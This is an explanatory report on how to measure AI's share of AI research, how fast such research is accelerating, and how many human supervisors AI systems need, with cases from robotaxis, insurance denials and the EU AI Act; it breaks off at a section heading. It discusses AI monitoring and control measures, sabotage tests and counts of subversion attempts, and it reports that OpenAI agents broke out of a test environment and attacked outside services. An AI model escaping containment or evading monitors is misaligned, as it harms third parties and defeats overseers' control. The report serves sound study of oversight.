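AI companies voluntarily publish what share of their AI research and development (R&D) they delegate to AI. This is the work of building better models, which includes choosing which ideas to test, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The companies have handed this work to their own models one task at a time, much as a bank automates complaint handling. But a better model can also do more of the research behind the next model, which may then arrive sooner and do an even larger share. The end point of this loop is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without people.

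Faster progress leaves people less time to notice a mistake and reverse it, though it isn't itself one of the four harms. Automation could also weaken researchers' oversight of what they build. A useful count of AI's share would have to track at least one of these effects.

### How the companies count

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August.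 By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was one step below "leads". The line between close direction and supervision is a matter of judgment, so a modest change in how people work with Claude can move a lot of work across it. The rise from 1% to 26% is probably real, but the change may have been more gradual than it looks.

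According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. It used its own models to make the ratings. If an engineer writes on Slack that Claude ran an evaluation overnight, and a colleague then spends an hour repairing it without telling anyone, the rating reflects only the message. A constant bias would not create a false trend, but a new rater or a change in what staff write down could. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

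AI's share of code is easier to calculate and much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code (code accepted into its shared software) at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. AI generates 50% of new code at Google, according to an earnings call by its parent company that Chan and colleagues cite. Neither figure shows how much of the code people would have written without AI. If an engineer writes 1,000 lines as before and AI adds 4,000 lines of extra tests, AI's share is 80%, even though the engineer has handed over no work.

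A company could instead report how often people had to intervene in its agents' work. This would be a better measure of the human contribution than the share of code written by AI, but a rate based only on successful tasks would leave out the failures. Suppose agents attempt 100 long tasks and succeed at 40, 22 of them with help. The intervention rate would be 55%, which suggests that agents complete nearly half of such tasks alone, but they completed only 18 of the 100 alone. An intervention could also be anything from a one-word answer to a day of rewriting.

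### One week of work, counted four ways

The companies' figures differ partly because they count different things. Suppose a researcher and an AI agent spend a week testing whether a new filter for training data improves a model.

| Task | Done by | Lines of merged code | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the experiment | Researcher | 0 | 6 |
| Write the filter and its tests | AI | 1,800 | 2 |
| Adapt the training code | Researcher | 200 | 10 |
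| Run and monitor the experiment | AI | 0 | 6 |
| Draw the charts | AI | 0 | 1 |
| Draft the report | AI | 0 | 1 |
| Check the AI's work | Researcher | 0 | 12 |
| Decide whether the next model will use the filter | Researcher | 0 | 12 |

AI wrote 90% of the code, did 50% of the tasks and worked 20% of the hours. It made neither of the two decisions that mattered (which experiment to run and whether to use the result), so its share of those decisions was 0%.

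These shares also depend on how hours and decisions are counted. If the agent's 10 hours of work would have taken a person 40, counting it as 40 hours raises AI's share of the hours from 20% to 50%. The agent also made hundreds of small choices, such as how to name a file or when to restart a failed run. If it made 500 of these and all of them count, AI made over 99% of the decisions. Anthropic's monitoring software examined more than a billion "agent decisions" in August 2026, and if decisions are counted that way, staff make almost none of the company's decisions.

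A rater using Anthropic's scale would also have to choose the unit of work. Half of the week could be AL4 if the rater treats it as eight separate tasks, but the whole week is AL3, with none of it led by Claude, if the rater treats it as one project that the researcher directed closely. A company under a cap could lower its share by describing its work in larger units, and an auditor would have trouble calling that description false.

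Even without a cap, companies have reasons to understate or overstate the figure. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and a cap would make that motive much stronger. A company that is selling shares might overstate automation to look far ahead of its rivals, and Anthropic listed on the stock exchange two months after it published the index.

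### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for automated AI research. Six of them use information about how a company organises its work.

| Metric | What a change could reveal | Who could collect it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI shapes choices such as launching a training run | Companies, through a survey at each sign-off | Staff understate AI's role to protect their reputation |
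| Researchers' time | People move from writing code to directing and reviewing AI | Companies, with tracking software that third parties could build | The company has changed its priorities |
| Headcount and performance | The company needs fewer researchers, or AI widens the gaps between them | Companies; outsiders can estimate headcount from sources such as LinkedIn | Funding or the job market has changed |
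| Distribution of computing power | Internal AI agents use more, relative to customers | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates from spending | Customer demand has fallen |
| Capital share of spending | Computing takes the place of labour | Companies, from their accounts | Training runs are larger or chips cost more |
| Permission lists | AI may take more actions without approval | Companies, from their access rules | Practice differs from the written rules |

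The remaining eight rely on tests, surveys and records of failures. Benchmarks show which research tasks AI could take over, and trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams show whether people still add anything. Staff can report how much faster AI makes them. Changes in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score show how quickly methods improve. To assess oversight, a company can instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see whether the company's controls catch it, test models for a tendency to misbehave, count real attempts at subversion, and record defects in work that AI produced. Outside organisations already run some of these tests, but most of the data would have to come from the companies.

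A metric that is easy to collect can still be hard to interpret on its own. The capital share is

capital share = (computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100%

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, a capital share of 75%. The next year it spends an additional $4 billion on one very large training run, and the share rises to 83% even though no researcher has handed over any tasks to AI. The distribution of computing power would show that the extra spending went to training rather than to agents doing research.

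This is why Chan and colleagues want the metrics read together. Computing power for internal agents may grow only because the whole company is growing, so they compare it with the power used to serve customers. A larger role for AI in high-stakes decisions is more worrying when defects in AI's work also become more frequent. Some of the figures would reveal strategy to competitors, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Candidates for this treatment include the figures on high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing power and the capital share.

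Anthropic reported that in one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D, and about 12% of the portion used for R&D that AI carried out. The company cautioned that some safety research needs a lot of human time and little computing power. Requiring a minimum share of computing power for safety would therefore favour the kinds of safety research that use the most computing power.

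Most of the fourteen metrics also record automation only after it has happened. Headcount may even rise until shortly before full automation, since people become more valuable while they do the last tasks that AI can't.

### Whether AI research has sped up

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of research, which is reached when AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that in its August 2026 risk report, the company did not believe its models had reached this threshold. Claude led 26% of the work that month, so in the company's judgment, having about a quarter of the work at AL4 had not doubled the pace of research.

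An outside assessment in November gave a higher estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

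METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain too. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. If the pace doubled, an 80% share would mean that it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR also cautioned that its measure covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Anthropic's policy uses a different baseline.

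Evidence from public models is more mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models appeared in 2024, well before Claude led any appreciable share of Anthropic's research. By August, Epoch's benchmarks showed no further speed-up, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

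Unreleased models may explain much of the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could see a steady trend with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic estimated a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer internal models. A regulator who relied on public releases would have learned of the acceleration late.

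The timing also counts against the "leads" share as a measure of speed. The pace picked up around October 2025, but four months later Claude still led less than 1% of the work. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, although 80,000 Hours says these can't explain why it lasted. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Work at AL3 may therefore have mattered more for speed than work at AL4. A review triggered when AI led 10% of the work would have come some months after the acceleration began.

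Staff surveys are a worse guide. In informal polls in October, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure of a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. Staff may also spend time on tasks that AI does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have done.

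Even an honest twelvefold gain is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, and the company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. The law, which comes from computer design, says that the steps nobody has accelerated limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

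S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up 55% of the work by a factor of 12 (p = 0.55, s = 12), the work as a whole goes about twice as fast (S ≈ 2). The other 45%, such as reviewing code or waiting for experiments to finish, then takes up about nine tenths of the total time.

### What supervision means when Claude leads

The definition of "leads" includes a person who supervises, but the index doesn't record what that person understands. Suppose Claude spends a night investigating why a training run failed and proposes a fix. One engineer traces the explanation through the logs, finds a mistake and has Claude correct it. Another reads the summary and approves the fix within a minute. Both cases are AL4, just as the benefits agency's share was the same whether a caseworker reviewed carefully or only clicked "approve". A company could also avoid AL5 by keeping a person in the loop whose only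 job is to press a button.

Automation also makes some kinds of oversight easier. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can monitor AI systems continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. Anthropic does this. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system that examines activity afterwards flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and escalated about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

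These figures show that software monitors nearly everything and people review very little of it, but not whether this is enough. A low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do. Such controls can fail. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

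Records of defects would be more informative about oversight than the share of AI-led work. Chan and colleagues suggest taking random samples of AI's output, noting how thoroughly people reviewed each item, and counting the defects found. Suppose 2% of carefully reviewed items turn out to be defective, compared with 6% of barely reviewed items. If the barely reviewed items grow from 20% to 70% of the total, the overall defect rate rises from 2.8% to 4.8% entirely because of weaker review, even though the AI has become no worse.

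Such records are hard to produce for research. A fault in a program usually shows up when someone runs it, but scientists may disagree for years about whether an analysis is wrong. The records also miss any loss of understanding that has not yet caused a defect, which is the reason to test people's comprehension directly.

### Choosing a threshold

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP found the letter too vague to act on and turned it into a conditional rule. Careful analysis would first identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what thresholds. Once a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power away from those activities.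 These resources could go to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

People disagree about pacing partly because they disagree about how much AI can accelerate research. The rule is politically attractive because someone who expects only a modest speed-up can accept a high threshold, because they think no company will ever reach it. IFP also thinks preparing now could prevent worse policy later, such as a broad ban on data centres after a public backlash.

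But the share of automated work is awkward to use as the rule's threshold, because the same one-point increase can barely change the speed of research or double it. Suppose automated work takes no time and everything else takes as long as before. Amdahl's law then reduces to S = 1/(1 − p), where p is the automated share and S is the overall speed-up. Raising the share from 25% to 26% increases the speed-up from 1.33 to 1.35, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases the speed-up from 50 to 100. Real research wouldn't follow this formula exactly, because experiments take time and computing power is limited, but the formula illustrates a warning from Chan and colleagues that automating the last bottleneck could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. A threshold of 90% might restrict companies long before there was much danger, and one of 99% might come too late.

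IFP leaves open which activities to cover but suggests their speed or the kind of capability they develop as possible tests. The second option requires someone to classify research by its purpose, which invites gaming. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, with an exemption for safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety. Research on making a model follow instructions reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful, so a company could truthfully classify the project as safety work and skip the wait.

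A threshold on speed avoids this problem and is closer to the feared harm, but Anthropic's experience shows how uncertain it can be whether the threshold has been met. After finding in August that its models had not reached the threshold, the company gave two assessments on consecutive days in November. In the safety document for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. In a filing for investors on 10 November, it said it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes both assessments and notes that they can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

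A law would have to specify which of these counts and how to treat the uncertainty. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3, a review trigger at twofold acceleration would be borderline if the law used the best estimate. It would not have been reached if the regulator had to be confident that the pace had at least doubled, but it would have been if a serious possibility were enough. Requiring that confidence may be reasonable for a cap that stops research. A review disrupts research much less, and waiting for certainty would use up the time that the review is meant to provide.

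The regulator would also need to see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the material from competitors, but a regulator could receive it in confidence. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A legal threshold would require the same access at every company it covers, even unwilling ones.

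## The number of human supervisors and the time they spend

A rule could be based on the number of people who supervise AI, or the time they have for it, instead of the amount of work AI does. Such rules are common in other fields. California, for example, allows an intensive care nurse no more than two patients. The equivalent for AI would be a minimum number of trained reviewers per thousand cases, or a minimum number of minutes per case. Staff and hours are easier to count than decisions because payrolls and shift schedules already record them. It is harder to find out how much checking the reviewers do in those hours.

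### How many cases people can review

The capacity of a review team is simple to calculate:

cases reviewable per day = reviewers × hours per reviewer ÷ time per case

Suppose 20 reviewers each spend six hours a day on cases. Together they can review 1,800 cases a day at four minutes each. If AI starts producing 9,000 cases a day, the team can keep spending four minutes per case and leave 7,200 cases (80%) unreviewed, or it can review every case for 48 seconds. Reviewing all 9,000 for four minutes each would take 100 reviewers.

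A manager might prefer to have the team glance at every case and read only those that look suspicious. If a glance takes 30 seconds, glancing at 9,000 cases takes 4,500 minutes, and the remaining 2,700 minutes are enough to read 675 cases properly. At 14,400 cases a day, glancing takes all the available time, leaving none for proper reading.

It also matters which cases the team reads. If 1% of the 9,000 cases contain an error, 1,800 cases picked at random contain about 18 of the 90 errors. If software ranks the cases by risk and the top 1,800 contain 60 of the errors, the same team sees more than three times as many errors in the same time. A rule on capacity would treat both ways of choosing cases alike.

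The formula also assumes that a case can wait until somebody is free. When it can't, the team needs slack. In a standard model of queues, in which one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and vary in length,

average wait = average time per case × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With four-minute cases, the average wait is four minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 16 minutes at 80% and 76 minutes at 95%. A large team with a shared queue does much better because somebody is usually free, but its waits also grow quickly once nearly everyone is busy. Staff who look idle may be the reason that the next urgent case gets a quick answer.

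### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver. When a car can't interpret something, such as an unusual road closure, it can request help from a person in a remote centre, and operators can't let urgent cases wait. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers of self-driving vehicles about the people who provide this help.

Only Waymo, a sister company of Google, gave figures from which outsiders can calculate a ratio of remote staff to vehicles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Together the agents are on duty for about 11,760 hours a week. The cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, which leaves at most about 1 minute 46 seconds of staff time per ride. Agents spend some of that time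 on chores such as checking whether a car is clean.

Whether one person for every 43 moving cars is enough depends on what the agents do. It would be far too few for remote driving, because a remote driver has to watch one car the whole time. It may be ample for advice, because an adviser can answer a question and move on to the next car. Waymo says that its agents neither drive the cars nor monitor them continuously, that an answer usually takes seconds, and that the car can reject it.

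Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as leaving the motorway. The table summarises the seven companies' replies.

| Company | What remote staff can do | What the company disclosed about staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Two US centres, 12-hour shifts |
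| May Mobility | Advise | A "relatively small number" of agents in one US centre |
| Motional | Advise | One US centre |
| Nuro | Advise | US centres |
| Tesla | Advise, and drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Two US centres |
| Waymo | Advise, and move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | About 70 agents on duty, half of them in the Philippines |
| Zoox | Advise | Several US centres |

Waymo has never used its 2 mph function outside training. Tesla wrote to Markey that staff can take control only when a car is stopped or nearly stopped and every other option has failed. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* reports that some Tesla cars still had a human monitor on board or a chase vehicle behind them. A ratio of remote staff to cars would leave out the people in both roles, so a company could change its ratio by moving staff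 between the road and the remote centre.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo also told Markey that its ratio of operators to vehicles was confidential. Anyone can calculate the average ratio from two numbers Waymo published, but the ratio in one city during a storm would be more informative, and only Waymo knows it. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, thinks companies hide these figures because the figures would reveal how limited the systems are.

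May Mobility gave a better reason, which is that companies define these figures differently. A former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene around 30 times a day, whereas Waymo reported 21 "disengagements" for all of 2020. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey calls the discrepancy unexplained, but the two figures may be counts of different events. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, Markey plans a bill that would force companies to disclose how often staff intervene. The bill would first need to define what counts as an intervention.

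### Ratios in law

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow a fully autonomous taxi to run with no one on board only if the city approves and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Buses and less autonomous taxis need a person on board. The American research centre that translated the guidelines had found no final version by October 2025.

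With one officer for every three vehicles, Waymo's fleet would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. Keeping 1,000 people on duty day and night would take about 4,200 employees, each working 40 hours a week. But the Chinese officers must be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency, while Waymo's staff act as advisers, so the Chinese ratio is a poor guide to how many people Waymo needs.

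An average also doesn't show how many supervisors are needed when supervision matters most. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes how a remote assistant spent hours checking cars and calling passengers when hail hit Beijing in September 2025 and Pony.ai's robotaxis pulled over. On 31 March 2026, nearly 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled together in Wuhan, according to an AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). A group of 100 cars would have about 33 officers at the Chinese ratio, but only two or three at Waymo's average. Those two or three would need help from colleagues assigned to other cars, who could help in a local storm but not if the whole fleet stopped.

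Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, calls in more people or makes fewer robotaxis available. This is a voluntary limit on AI based on oversight capacity. Unlike a fixed ratio, it responds to actual demand, but Zoox decides for itself when its staff are too busy.

California could impose something similar. Its rules of April 2026 allow the motor vehicle department to restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules also include new standards for remote staff, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Depending on their permit, companies must report system failures, collisions and vehicles that get stuck, according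 to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The department could use these reports to tell when a fleet has become too large for its staff. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of journeys with no responsible person in the vehicle, but it sets no ratio and leaves the operators' detailed duties to regulations.

A ratio can also serve a purpose other than safety. *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a plan that would in effect require one person per car, and finds that protecting drivers' jobs was a bigger motive than safety. One person per car makes sense for that goal even if the person never touches the wheel.

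More supervisors do not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because supervisors make mistakes too. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. The car was supposed to reject unsafe advice. Counting supervisors would not have revealed the agent's error or the car's failure to reject it.

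### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

In health insurance, the time doctors spent on each case revealed a problem that a count of the doctors would have missed. In March 2023, the American newsrooms ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Software at Cigna, a large US insurer, flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. A company doctor then signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

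That adds up to about 100 hours of medical review, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that the process sped up payment for routine procedures. A denial could still leave a patient with the bill, but Cigna said the process did not deny anybody care because patients had already had the treatment.

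Several states have since passed laws that require a clinician to make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Texas's SB 815 forbids insurers' reviewers from letting an automated system make any part of an adverse decision. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgment. None of the three laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload.

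Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so reviews like those at Cigna would probably break these rules where they apply. A regulator would still have to discover the violations. ProPublica relied on internal documents, and an insurer that expects an inspection can make its logs look better by having doctors leave each file open for five minutes while they do something else.

A cap on caseloads is somewhat harder to evade because a doctor signs every denial. A doctor who works six hours a day and needs five minutes per denial can sign 72 a day. According to ProPublica, one Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, or roughly 2,900 per working day. A cap would have exposed this at once. The insurer could spread the signatures over more doctors, but it would need about 40 to cover that one doctor's claims. Those doctors would have time to read the claims, though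 the cap could not show whether they did.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU regulates oversight by describing what the supervisor must be able to do. Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their capabilities and limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Supervisors must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

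The Act requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risk, but it doesn't say how many supervisors a system needs or how long they should spend on a case. Article 14 sets a number only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. Even for these systems, the Act sets no minimum time for the check.

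These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The lack of a number is defensible, since a credit decision and a medical scan need different amounts of attention. But it also allows an organisation to assign one well-trained, fully authorised person to 9,000 cases a day. Anyone who objected would have to argue that this oversight is not "effective", and would need evidence about how well people catch AI's mistakes.

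### Whether reviewers notice errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received correct suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors given only correct suggestions scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

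The average understates the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half the second group's cases contained no error. If these doctors did as well on the correct cases as the first group did, they scored about 62% on the flawed ones. They still caught or ignored many of the errors, but the study was small, and people who know they are in an experiment may be more alert than usual.

People seem to check AI suggestions less critically when finding an error creates more work for them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Similarly, a reviewer may have to write a justification to overturn a denial but need only one click to approve it. Participants who were sceptical of AI found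 more of the errors, but a rule that only counts reviewers doesn't account for their attitudes to AI.

Real errors are also much rarer than in the Pakistani experiment. One study cited in Naito's *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45% in AI summaries of clinical notes. People are worse at finding what they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

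*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, describes flight-simulator studies in which even professional pilots followed faulty prompts or overlooked problems that the automation had missed. Error rates reached around 55%, even though the pilots had the information needed to catch the mistake in front of them. The article recommends that supervisors regularly practise without the system, as pilots do, because people who only review gradually lose the skill.

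These studies suggest that reviewers need enough time for each case, but that minutes per case are a poor measure of the quality of oversight. Planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers find would measure it more directly. Airports do this with baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. An organisation could cheat by planting obvious errors, so someone outside it would have to choose them.

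### Limiting AI's output to what people can process

If reviewers can't keep up with AI, a regulator could slow the AI down. Hiroki Naito proposes this in *The Supervision Paradox*, a preprint whose fourth version still had no peer review at the end of March 2026. Naito heads a company that sells advice on AI governance, and declares this in the paper. The argument starts from three premises: people remain legally liable for what AI does, there is a biological limit to how much they can check, and competition keeps pushing AI's output past that limit. Of the three, only output can be changed, so Naito would restrict it:

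permitted output = the smaller of AI's possible output and what people can check

In the example of the 20 reviewers, the AI could produce 9,000 cases a day but would have to stop at 1,800. *The Supervision Paradox* lists four ways to enforce such a limit: a hard cap on the number of AI-assisted cases a supervisor may approve per day, a ban on approving cases in batches, a forced delay before the "approve" button becomes active, and a cap on the share of a process that AI may handle on its own. The ban on batches would have prevented the 50 denials in ten seconds. The last method is a cap on the delegation share and has the same weaknesses.

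The first two measures are fairly easy to verify because they leave traces in the software. The delay is weaker, since a reviewer can look away until the button lights up. Naito does not test any of the four measures, and presents the argument as one that follows if its premises hold. The argument covers only decisions where a mistake is very harmful and no formal check can establish the right answer, such as difficult medical or judicial decisions. It does not cover programs that software can verify automatically.

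Naito's follow-up, *Flow-by-Flow*, refines the limit to the number of cases multiplied by the mental effort each one takes a reviewer. Part of that effort is triage (deciding whether a case needs attention at all), and Naito argues that this part does not shrink as AI improves. In the example, where each glance takes 30 seconds, 9,000 glances would still take 4,500 minutes even if the AI made so few errors that only ten cases a day needed careful reading. But if software can reliably pick out those ten, the glances become unnecessary, and the argument then depends on how reliable the software is.

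### When better AI needs fewer supervisors

The companies' main objection to any fixed ratio is that AI improves. Waymo told Markey that its cars now request help less often per mile, that most requests are resolved before an agent answers, and that staffing will change accordingly. If a fleet doubles its mileage while requests per mile fall by half, the number of requests stays the same, and the same staff can handle them. A law that required twice as many agents would make the company pay for staff it didn't need.

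Waymo has not published the figures that would confirm this. Motional says unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The mix has changed, but the total could have risen or fallen. The cars may always need some help. Philip Koopman, a researcher on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, expects people to have a role in the cars' safety for the foreseeable future.

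Naito rejects the objection. The expected loss from AI is

expected loss = p × N × L

where p is the probability that an error gets past both the AI and its supervisor, N is the number of cases and L is the average cost of an error. Naito argues that p can never reach zero, so the loss must grow without limit as N does. A better AI may even raise p, because reviewers who trust it check less.

The first part of this does not follow. If N doubles every year and p halves, the expected number of errors stays constant even though p never reaches zero. The loss grows without limit only if p falls more slowly than N rises, and whether it does depends on the case. N is also limited in practice, since a country has only so many patients and loan applicants.

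The point about trust is more serious, but the experiment with hidden tools suggests that it need not be decisive. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 cases and miss errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. If half the cases contain an error, they miss 7% of 5,000 errors, or 350. If 1% do, they miss 30% of 100, or 30. Their miss rate is about four times higher, but they miss less than a tenth as many errors. The number of cases would have to grow almost twelvefold to cancel this gain. If AI output does grow that fast, Naito's warning applies, and an attentive person is also less likely to see each remaining error.

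Better tools can also reduce the need for reviewers, though not every tool helps. Naito cites a review of 35 studies in which neither explanations of the AI's reasoning nor feedback meant to adjust people's trust reduced automation bias. Selecting cases by risk has worked better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two kinds of breast cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the other, AI scored the images for risk, and only those with a high score got two readers. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings (61,248 instead of 109,692) and found more cancers (6.4 per thousand women instead of 5.0), with a similar rate of false alarms. A law requiring two human readers per mammogram would have ruled out this approach.

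The trial justified the smaller staff by comparing results with and without AI, which no robotaxi company has done publicly for its remote agents. A regulator could set a cautious default ratio of agents to vehicles and lower it for companies that supply such evidence, including evidence of how they handle many vehicles needing help at once. Companies whose cars need less and less help would then have a reason to release the figures they now withhold.

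## Whether people still understand work done by AI

A reviewer can have plenty of time for each case and still approve work that nobody in the organisation could explain. A rule could therefore be based on whether the people responsible for a piece of work can explain it and could do it without AI. An examiner can test both, but this takes hours of expert time. Looking for signs of understanding in existing records takes less time.

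### Traces of attention in code reviews

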